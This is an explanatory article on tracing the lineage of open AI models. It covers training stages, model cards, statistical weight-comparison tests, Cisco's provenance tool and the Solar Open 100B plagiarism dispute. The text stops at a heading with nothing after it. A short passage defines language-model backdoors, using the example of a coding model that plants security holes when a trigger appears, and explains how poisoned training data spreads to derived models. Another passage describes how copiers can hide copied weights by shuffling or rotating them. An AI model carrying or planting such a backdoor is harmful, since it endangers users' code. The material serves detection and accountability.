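# The training history of open AI models: tracing parent models, verifying data contributors and detecting injected pre-training data

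## What a model's training history is and why it is rarely known

A language model is a program that predicts text, and almost everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of its computation affects the next. The model's training history is the account of how the weights got their values. It covers which documents the developers collected, the order in which the model processed them, the settings used, and whether training started from random numbers or from someone else's finished model. The chain of parent models and training stages that produced the weights is the model's lineage.

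Many developers now publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model, run it and fine-tune it, which means altering the weights with additional data (Mint, *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*). People who fine-tune a model often upload the result to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public model records there. A typical download consists of the weights and a few small files that describe the architecture and the vocabulary. None of these files lists the training documents, and the only information about a parent model is what the uploader or their software entered.

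The gap matters most when something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, which gives a single actor more chances to introduce a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is accountable. A faulty open model also cannot be recalled. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found it too flattering, but it could not do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

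### The stages of training and the evidence they leave

Developers first collect web pages, code, scientific papers and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each source to use. Any person, organisation, website or model whose material ends up in the training data is a data contributor, though the people and organisations often don't know it. Crawl lists, filtering code and mixing proportions are the evidence from this stage, and outsiders can see them only if the developer publishes them.

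A document's presence in a developer's published collection does not show that the model trained on it. For its Olmo 3 model family, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned source text and, separately, the mix of about 6 trillion tokens it prepared for pre-training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A mix can leave out parts of the pool and repeat others.

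Pre-training turns the text into weights, which start as random numbers. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, works out for every weight in which direction a small change would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. That is one gradient step. In its simplest form:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

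Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $B_t$ for the batch and $L$ for the error. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error grows for each weight, and $\eta$ scales the step in the opposite direction. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, used 5.5 trillion tokens. With an illustrative batch size of 5 million tokens, that would take 1.1 million steps.

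Developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so that they can resume training after a crash or study how the model developed. The checkpoints, the data order and the settings make up the training record. This record is the best evidence of a model's history, but few developers let outsiders see it.

Many developers then add mid-training, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a stage between large-scale pre-training and task-specific work, used for purposes such as adapting a model to new subject areas and longer inputs. Ettinger and colleagues mid-trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. For the 32B model, they ran mid-training twice in parallel, merged the resulting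 weights, and then trained on another 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents.

The result is a base model, a model that has been through large-scale pre-training and that others then adapt. This one's lineage forks and rejoins before anyone outside Ai2 modifies the model. It has also already been trained on instruction data, so a base model's training data is not necessarily all raw web text.

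A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers then apply instruction tuning. The Olmo 3 team trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program or another model scores the attempts. Reinforcement learning has no natural end point, and Ai2's launch post, *Olmo 3*, describes resuming it on the 32B reasoning model for 21 more days on 224 GPUs and publishing the result as Olmo 3.1. An outsider without the training record sees this stage mostly in the model's behaviour, such as the conversation format it expects, how it refuses requests and the phrases it often uses.

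Any model that other people make from the published weights after release is a derived model. Their fine-tuning usually uses far less data than pre-training and changes the weights only slightly, so the derived model's weights stay close to its parent's. An investigator can use this similarity to identify the parent even when the uploader has deleted every written record of it.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. The result then resembles several parents at once.

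Compression makes a model smaller, most often through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. According to the model card for IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the developers rounded only one group of layers to 8-bit numbers, with one shared scale for each block of 128 by 128 weights, and left the other linear layers at 16 bits. Third parties also compress models. DreamFoundries' *K2 Horizon 7B MLX 6-bit* is a 6-bit copy of a smaller model in the same family, and its page names the original, the original developer and the licence. Rounding makes the weights less precise but keeps their overall pattern, so the link to the original can be detected from the weights as well as read on the page.

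Distillation is harder to detect because it means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B (the parent model) on text generated by DeepSeek's own R1 (a data contributor). Comparing weights will reveal Qwen but not R1, even though the reasoning came from R1. DeepSeek included both in the model's name, but a less open developer could have left out either.

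### Open-weight and fully open models

How much of this evidence outsiders get depends on what the developer releases. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data. According to Mint, Inkling, which the American startup Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is an open-weight model.

A developer may release a finished model without the earlier models it was trained from. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba published the finished Qwen 3 32B but not its base model, and they count Qwen 3 among the models whose developers do not disclose their pre-training or mid-training data. This lack of disclosure has made some research results hard to interpret. Some experimenters found that training such models with spurious rewards improved their scores as much as training with correct ones. One explanation is that the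 mid-training data included the test questions, but only the developer can check this.

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is the clearest current example. Ai2 published its data pools, exact data mixes, training and filtering code, logs and checkpoints from every stage, so an outsider can load the model from an earlier point in training or search its training text. Repeating the whole run as a check would be expensive. The first 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million.

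Developers also apply the label "fully open" to their own models. On 3 September 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion weights. MBZUAI (2026) announced that all six were fully open and that it had released their weights, code, training data and methodology. But on the card for the 375-billion-weight flagship, IFM wrote that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". The card for the 7-billion-weight model, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, lists intermediate checkpoints as already released. IFM may since have released the rest of the flagship's materials, but at launch the flagship was only open-weight, and readers would have had to check the files one by one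 to know that.

The best-known formal standard, the Open Source AI Definition, requires less than full openness. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 in October 2024. The standard requires the weights, the code and "data information", which is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that others can obtain, free or for a fee, and where to get it.

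The definition does not require the developer to release the training data. Some data is private or under someone else's copyright, and requiring its release would have excluded models trained on, for example, medical records. As a result, a model can satisfy the definition even when outsiders cannot inspect part of what it was trained on. The definition sets terms for reuse, and outsiders still have to trust the developer's description of the data, even if it is thorough.

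Few developers do even that. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for its September 2026 report on open-source AI and found that none supplied the complete data recipe the definition calls for, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, found that data transparency was declining. In 2025, for the first time, open-weight models overtook those the study counts as truly open source.

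### What model cards record

If a model has no published training record, the first place to look is its model card, a documentation page written by the uploader, with a few structured tags for details such as the licence, datasets and parent model. Cards have become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found cards for 42.8% of 74,970 models, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found them for 67% of 1.86 million models.

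A model card helps here only if it describes the model's lineage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed about 800,000 models, using a language model to read their cards. At least 36% of the models had no card, and about 35% of the remaining cards held nothing useful about the model's origin. Many of the informative cards named the root of the model's family but not its immediate parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones identified the actual parent, or about 165,000 models, one in five of the total. The estimate is two years old and rests on a small manual sample, but it illustrates a distinction people often miss, between knowing that a model is "a Llama" and knowing which of many thousand Llama derivatives it came from.

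Even less information is available about training data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined the 148,729 models that had at least one "like" in August 2025 and their declared ancestors, 152,246 models in total. They could connect only 39,942 of these, about 26%, to a training dataset, even when they counted datasets declared only by an ancestor. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names that uploaders entered did not lead to an identifiable dataset. Credit to data contributors is often lost too. Only 27.59% of models trained on a dataset with a proper licence text and copyright notice kept the notice.

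In software security, a bill of materials lists every component in a product. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic generator to produce a similar list for each of 97,940 AI models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required fields, which do little more than identify the model, but the fields for limitations, safety risks and a meaningful description were weak or empty. An automatic tool can miss what a developer explained in a linked paper, so these results may understate what a person could find. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a supply-chain study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong.

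All these percentages count every repository equally, regardless of how many people use it, which makes documentation look worse than it is for a typical user. In the 2024 count, the 42.8% of models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) likewise cites a comparison in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher for documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. But the releases that Mozilla examined were notable ones, and they still lacked the data recipe.

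Documentation also deteriorates from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues trace the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, in which one base model has 146 descendants over five generations. That model has 18 direct children, 5 of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. Across the whole site, a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derived models have a card that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated". In about 15% of the parent-child pairs where the researchers could compare licences, the child had a different one. The changes tended to be from restrictive to permissive terms, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's licence. Someone who reads only the latest model's card may therefore learn little about the model's origin and misunderstand what they are allowed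 to do with it.

### Layered products, false cards and mixed parentage

Information about a model's training history can be false as well as missing. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* warns that uploaders can strip or edit metadata, and that a model whose card claims training from scratch may be a modified copy of someone else's. Readers can't tell from the model's page whether such a claim is true. Disclosure laws and digital signatures help with parts of this problem, but a signature identifies who signed a card without confirming that its contents are accurate.

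Even a company that sells an AI product may not know the full training history of the model behind it. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Cursor can describe the training it added, but it cannot list the documents used to train Kimi 2.5 unless Moonshot AI discloses them. There is nothing improper about building a model this way, and Help Net Security notes that similar dependencies exist across much of the industry.

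Merged models are harder still to trace because each has two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their main analysis, since lineages with several parents per model don't form a tree. They found merges much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but a single merge in the middle of a lineage brings in every ancestor of every parent, each with its own data and its own gaps in documentation. The R1 distillation has the same effect, because the data DeepSeek trained R1 on influenced the Qwen derivative through text that R1 wrote.

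### Why nobody can read the data back out of the weights

An investigator who distrusts the documentation still has the weights, and these at least are not hearsay. But training destroys most of the information about where they came from. If the step size stays constant, adding up the gradient steps gives

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

The download contains the total, $w_T$, but not the starting weights $w_0$ or any of the terms in the sum. Many different collections of documents could lead to nearly the same total, just as different deposits can add up to the same bank balance. The order of the documents also affects the total, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

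A model is much smaller than the text it was trained on. A 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes up 64 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pre-training come to about 22 terabytes, which is some 340 times as much, or 172 tokens per weight. An influential earlier analysis estimated that about 20 tokens per weight makes the most efficient use of computing power, while *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports hundreds to thousands for recent production systems. Developers train for that long because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run, but this also means that each weight summarizes more and more text.

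Some traces of the training data remain in the model. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occurred many times in the data, and they often predict a text they were trained on slightly better than a comparable text they were not. An investigator can use these traces to test a specific suspicion, but cannot recover the full list of documents from them.

### Hashes, p-values, false alarms and backdoors

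Several of the tests for such suspicions rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Two downloads with equal hashes are therefore the same file. However, hashes can't show whether two different files are related. DreamFoundries made its 6-bit copy directly from IFM's model, yet the two files have unrelated hashes. A single gradient step would also give the model file an unrelated hash.

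A developer can also use a hash as a commitment, a value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. The developer can publish the hash of a data file today and reveal the file to an auditor next year, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed it in between. If an outsider might guess the content, the developer mixes in a secret random number before hashing, so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it. A commitment proves that the file is the same one, but not that the model was trained on it.

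Most other evidence about lineage is statistical. Suppose an auditor scores the similarity of 1,000 pairs of unrelated models. If 3 of those pairs score at least as high as the pair under suspicion, the p-value is about 0.003. This is how often a score at least that high would occur if the suspected pair were unrelated. It is not the probability that the pair is unrelated, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was to begin with.

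A test's false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags at a given threshold. A rate of 1% may be good enough for a single dispute between two companies, but an auditor who used the same test to search all 2.9 million Hugging Face records for copies of one model would flag about 29,000 unrelated models.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a programming model might write sound code except when a request mentions a particular company, in which case it inserts a security hole. The company's name is the trigger, and ordinary testing will miss the behaviour unless a tester happens to type it. An attacker can try to create a backdoor by fine-tuning a model and re-uploading it, or by getting poisoned documents into a base model's training data. In the second case, every model derived from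 that base model may inherit the behaviour.

Someone who asks where a model came from may therefore be asking which parent it has, which data it learned from, or whether any of that data was harmful. Evidence that answers one of these questions does little to answer the others. If an auditor proves that a company's model descends from Olmo 3, Ai2's records show the data used up to Olmo 3's release, but the company's own fine-tuning data remains unknown. Even if the company published that data too and proved that it used exactly those files, so that all of the roughly 6 trillion tokens behind the model were open to inspection, a few pages planted among them could still pass for ordinary text.

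## Finding the parent model by comparing weights

An investigator who has downloaded two models can compare their weights one by one, without relying on their model cards. A fine-tuned model should nearly match its parent, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by the Korean startup Sionic AI, measured this in INTELLECT-3, a documented fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, which comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The analysis covers one small group of weights whose values average about 1. Fine-tuning had moved these weights by about 0.0005 on average in the first layer and by about a millionth in layer 40.

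Two models trained separately have no such closeness, even if they learned from the same text. Each starts from its own random numbers, and nothing in training pulls a weight in one model towards the weight at the same position in the other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and depends on the angle between the two:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

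The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and close to 0 for long lists of unrelated numbers scattered evenly around zero. Most weights in a language model are scattered roughly evenly around zero, but a public accusation in January 2026 relied on some that are not.

### Reordering and rotating the weights

Someone who wants to hide a copy doesn't need to retrain it. Much of a language model consists of blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each with thousands of internal units. In the most common design, a block turns an input $x$ into

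$$f(x)=D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big)$$

Row $i$ of the matrices $G$ and $U$ determines how strongly unit $i$ responds, and column $i$ of $D$ determines what that unit adds to the output. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The output is a sum over units, so their order doesn't matter. Someone who copies the model can therefore shuffle the rows of $G$ and $U$ and the columns of $D$ in the same way without changing the model's behavior. A position-by-position comparison then pairs each unit with an unrelated one, and the similarity drops to about zero.

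A copier can use rotation where the model applies a matrix $A$ and then a matrix $B$ with nothing in between. The copier picks any rotation $R$ and stores $RA$ and $BR^\top$ instead. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, $(BR^\top)(RA)=BA$, so the output stays the same although nearly every stored number has changed.

### A statistical test of independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from independent random weights. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one learned from the other's outputs.

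To calculate a p-value, the auditor needs to know how similar unrelated models are, but training hundreds of them would cost too much. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the second model with copies of the first whose units have been shuffled. Before training, all units in a block get random numbers from the same source, and the usual training algorithms treat every unit alike. If the random numbers had come out in another order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. The developer was therefore just as likely to have produced any of the shuffled copies as the real first model. An unrelated second model should be no more similar to the real first model than to the shuffled copies.

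The auditor makes $T$ shuffled copies and counts the number $k$ that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. Leaving ties aside, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{T+1}$$

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is too weak for searching a large repository. A faster version of the test avoids this limit. For each MLP block, it calculates the cosine similarity between every row of $U$ in one model and every row in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. The Spearman rank correlation measures how well the pairing keeps the original order:

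$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of unit $i$. A standard formula converts $r$ into a p-value for the block, and Fisher's method combines the p-values from all blocks by summing $-2\ln p$. For a model with 32 blocks, the total would be about 64 by chance. If every block had a modest p-value of 0.01, the total would be about 295, which is practically impossible by chance.

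The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same Llama-7B architecture and known parentage. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had negligible p-values, typically below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, the limit of the computer's number format. For the unrelated pairs listed in the main text, the faster versions of the test gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. An auditor could multiply the tiny p-values by 2.9 million, to account for comparing a model with every record on Hugging Face, and still not expect a false alarm. Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. CodeLlama is a descendant of Llama 2, but its predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were.

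The test also linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to its ancestor Llama 2 despite further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model with 70 billion weights from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

To look for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They compared the two at four points in training with four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

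### Disguised and rebuilt copies

The mathematical guarantee limits false accusations. If the first model meets the test's assumptions, the test will rarely give a low p-value for an unrelated second model, whatever its supplier did to it. There is no similar guarantee that the test will detect a copy, because shuffling the copy's units after fine-tuning produces an ordinary-looking result.

To catch shuffled copies, Zhu and colleagues run the same text through both models and pair up their units twice, once by the values of $Gx$ and once by the values of $Ux$. A copier has to shuffle $G$ and $U$ together or the model stops working, so the two pairings agree in a shuffled copy but not in unrelated models. Rotating the numbers that pass between blocks shouldn't help the copier either, because the matching change in $G$ and $U$ cancels the rotation of $x$.

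This robust version hasn't been proven to give valid p-values, although on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. To try to defeat it, the researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, replaced one MLP block with a randomly initialized block of twice the width, and trained the new block for 10,000 steps to imitate the old one. They repeated this separately for each of the 32 blocks. The rebuilt blocks still matched their Llama 2 counterparts, with a value below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ for the first. This is a surprisingly strong result, but each trial replaced only one block, so it doesn't show what would happen if a copier rebuilt every block at once.

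The robust test also works on parts of models. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning layers and units from the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one model with every block of the other and worked out which of the 32 original blocks had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. In the first block, the 8,192 surviving units were spread across the original 14,336.

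A match between two models' weights doesn't show which model is the parent, or whether both descend from a third. Investigators need release dates, documentation or intermediate checkpoints to establish that. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues argue that measuring similarity between fixed models misses how a model changes, so they check whether the changes in its weights are consistent with the changes in its knowledge. They report reliable results for language models, image generators and classifiers. Once investigators know the parent, the differences between the two sets of weights can also help them search for backdoors.

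### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit combines several weaker comparisons into one score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for calling two models related. A user can compare two models or check one against a database of about 150 base models.

The score combines five signals. Two come from the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. One compares the geometric relationships between embeddings, and the other compares their lengths, which partly reflect how often each token occurred in training. The other three compare the weights of the normalization layers, how the overall size of the weights varies with depth, and the weights themselves in a sample of layers.

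These signals fail in different ways. Shuffling units would ruin the direct comparison of weights, whereas rotating the embeddings preserves the angles and distances between them. Unrelated models trained on similar text may have similar embedding lengths, because token frequencies depend partly on the language. Cisco also calculates how much the models' vocabularies overlap but leaves this out of the score, because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as StableLM and Pythia do.

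Cisco reports that the tool misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs, an accuracy of 96.4%, on a test set of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs that Cisco assembled itself. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers at half the width or rebuilding its vocabulary, so the tool appears to have missed related pairs rather than flagged unrelated ones. But even a perfect result on 56 unrelated pairs is compatible with a false positive rate of about 5%, which is far too high for a search of all of Hugging Face.

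The tool's first stage is harder to defend as described. It compares the two models' configuration files before loading any weights, and Cisco claims in its announcement that models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related". But Cisco also explains there that modern model families share architectures and that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights.

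Applied literally to the 21 Llama-7B models, this rule would classify all 210 pairs as related and be wrong about 141 of them (67%). The software may make fewer of these errors than its description implies. Cisco reports that ambiguous cases go on to the weight comparison, and that the tool correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture. Small differences between configuration files might also send some of the 141 pairs to the weight comparison. Still, a user who gets a "related" verdict from the first stage alone should run the weight comparison before accusing anyone.

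### An answer key from NVIDIA's Nemotron models

Cisco later tried its weight score on models with documented parents from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Some Nemotron models are built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on NVIDIA's own base models. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) ranked the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue by similarity to each of 37 Nemotron models and counted how many of the 15 nearest were Qwen models. They skipped the architecture stage and write that a shared architecture does not by itself establish a model's provenance. The researchers work for Cisco and for VAIL, a company with its own fingerprinting method.

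| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Number of models | Average Qwen share of the 15 nearest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0% |

Qwen models make up 12.0% of the catalogue, which is the share of neighbours expected by chance. The Qwen-based group had 1.74 times that share (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). Randomly reassigning the models to the three groups produced an ordering this clear about once in 100,000 tries. VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, put the groups in the same order.

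The signal thus survived NVIDIA's further training, but the study doesn't show that the tool can identify an individual model's parent. A 20.9% share of 15 neighbours is about 3 Qwen models, compared with about 2 by chance. The Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own also have the same range of shares, so one model's share can't show which group it belongs to. Some of the other neighbours may be sibling Nemotron models, which would count as NVIDIA's even if they also descend from Qwen.

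The documents sometimes show a longer chain of parent models than the brand name suggests. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made from Alibaba's weights.

### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

Similarity scores caused a public dispute in South Korea at the start of 2026. The government was spending more than 200 billion won over five years on five teams developing Korean foundation models, and it required them to build the models "from scratch". One team, the startup Upstage, released Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025.

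On 1 January, Sionic AI's chief executive, Seok-hyun Ko, posted an analysis on GitHub, a code-sharing site, alleging that Solar was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air. Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) dates the post a day earlier. Ko called it regrettable that a taxpayer-funded project had received what looked like a modified Chinese model.

Ko's main evidence was the LayerNorm weights. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable size, then multiply each by a learned factor called a LayerNorm weight. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found 96.8% similarity in certain sections, while Dong-A Ilbo quotes a cosine similarity of 0.989. He expected about 0.38 for independent models. He also pointed to similarities in the code and the tokenizer.

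Sung-hoon Kim, who runs Upstage, denied the claim within two hours and invited Ko and others to a public examination the next day, according to ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*. Some in the industry were already warning that similar weights alone could not prove how a model had been trained.

### How unrelated weights can be 97% similar

Developers usually start LayerNorm weights at 1, and in many models they stay positive. This is enough to produce a high cosine similarity. Take two independent lists of $d$ numbers, each with mean $m$ and spread (standard deviation) $s$. When the numbers are multiplied in pairs, the random parts cancel on average and the sum comes to about $dm^2$. Each list has a length of about $\sqrt{d(m^2+s^2)}$, so

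$$\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

With $m=1$ and $s=0.18$, this gives a cosine similarity of $1/1.0324$, or about 97%, for two models with no shared ancestry. With $s=0.182$, it gives the reported 96.8%. The two models can also have different means, because multiplying every value in a list by a constant doesn't change its cosine similarity with another list.

Subtracting each list's mean before the comparison removes this effect, and the result is the Pearson correlation. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.987. Subtracting their means gives (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0), which are exact opposites, so the correlation is −1. Dong-A Ilbo reports that Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, recommended the Pearson correlation for this reason during the dispute.

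Sionic AI later repeated its own analysis with this correction and added two comparison models, INTELLECT-3 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

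By Ko's original measure, Solar was more similar to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model it had supposedly copied. The LayerNorm lists of matching Solar and GLM layers had an average correlation of 0.013, only slightly higher than the 0.011 for mismatched layers. Each list has 4,096 numbers, and chance correlations between lists of that length are typically around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

The corrected figures rule out an ordinary fine-tune, which would have left the LayerNorm weights almost unchanged, as in INTELLECT-3, but they don't rule out a disguised copy. Reordering the numbers that pass between layers also reorders the LayerNorm weights, so the correlation falls to about zero while the cosine similarity stays high, as with independent models. But reordering alone would keep the same set of values, so it can't explain why Solar's LayerNorm weights average 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's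 about 1. Sionic AI concluded only that LayerNorm weights aren't enough to tell whether Solar was derived from GLM.

### Upstage's public showing and the apology

Kim held the examination in Seoul on 2 January before about 70 people from industry and government and about 2,000 online viewers, according to Digital Today. He defined "from scratch" as starting from random weights and doing all the training oneself, but considered it acceptable to reuse a published architecture or code for running the model. He then showed checkpoints and the training log that Upstage had kept on Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs. Dong-A Ilbo reported that the prediction error started high and fell during training. If the run had begun with GLM's finished weights, the error would normally have started much lower.

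This was the most useful evidence at the event because it concerned the training itself. But it was Upstage's own record, shown on a screen, and viewers couldn't confirm that the logged run had produced the published weights. Confirming this would require a formal training record that outsiders can check.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He pointed out that LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar. This figure is correct. Solar has two lists of 4,096 LayerNorm weights in each of its 48 layers and one more list at the end, for a total of 397,312 out of 102.6 billion weights. But a small group of weights can identify a parent, as INTELLECT-3 shows, and the group's small share of the model is not evidence of whether the other 99.9996% were copied.

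Kim's answer on the tokenizer was better. Solar shares about 80,000 vocabulary entries with GLM, or 41% of its own 196,000, and he said tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. The overlap is 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000, still well below 70%.

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), dated three days after the event, acknowledges the similarities in design. Upstage kept the arrangement of Solar's experts, the subnetworks that handle different tokens, close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each token, Solar uses 8 of 128 experts and one shared expert. But the report also lists differences from GLM-4.5, including the width of the experts, the vocabulary and the absence of the dense layers that GLM-4.5 uses at the start. Converting GLM-4.5 into Solar would have meant rebuilding much of the model, not just fine-tuning it.

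Ko removed his original analysis. 이 reports in *업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박…"처음부터 설계"* that Ko instead argued that Solar had used most of GLM's training code without saying so. Kim replied that Upstage couldn't have copied training code that leading developers don't publish. But he said Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase for running the model, and had updated its licence notice to credit the source correctly.

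On 3 January Ko publicly apologized. He said he had thought it right to raise a matter of national importance quickly, before further checks inside and outside his company. Upstage remained in the project and released its second-round model, Solar Open 2, in July (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"*).

### The earlier dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A similar dispute in July 2025 ended less clearly. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer in each model, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had used some open-source code in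 line with the licences.

Ko's error doesn't explain Pangu's correlation of 0.927, because a correlation already subtracts the mean. But each curve has only a few dozen points, and unrelated models can have curves of similar shape. Sionic AI found that the overall size of one set of LayerNorm weights grows with depth in both Solar and GLM. The 0.927 is therefore strong evidence only if unrelated pairs rarely reach it. Huawei responded with a written statement and didn't show its training logs publicly, so outsiders had much less evidence to examine than they later had with Solar.

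## Finding the parent model from outputs alone

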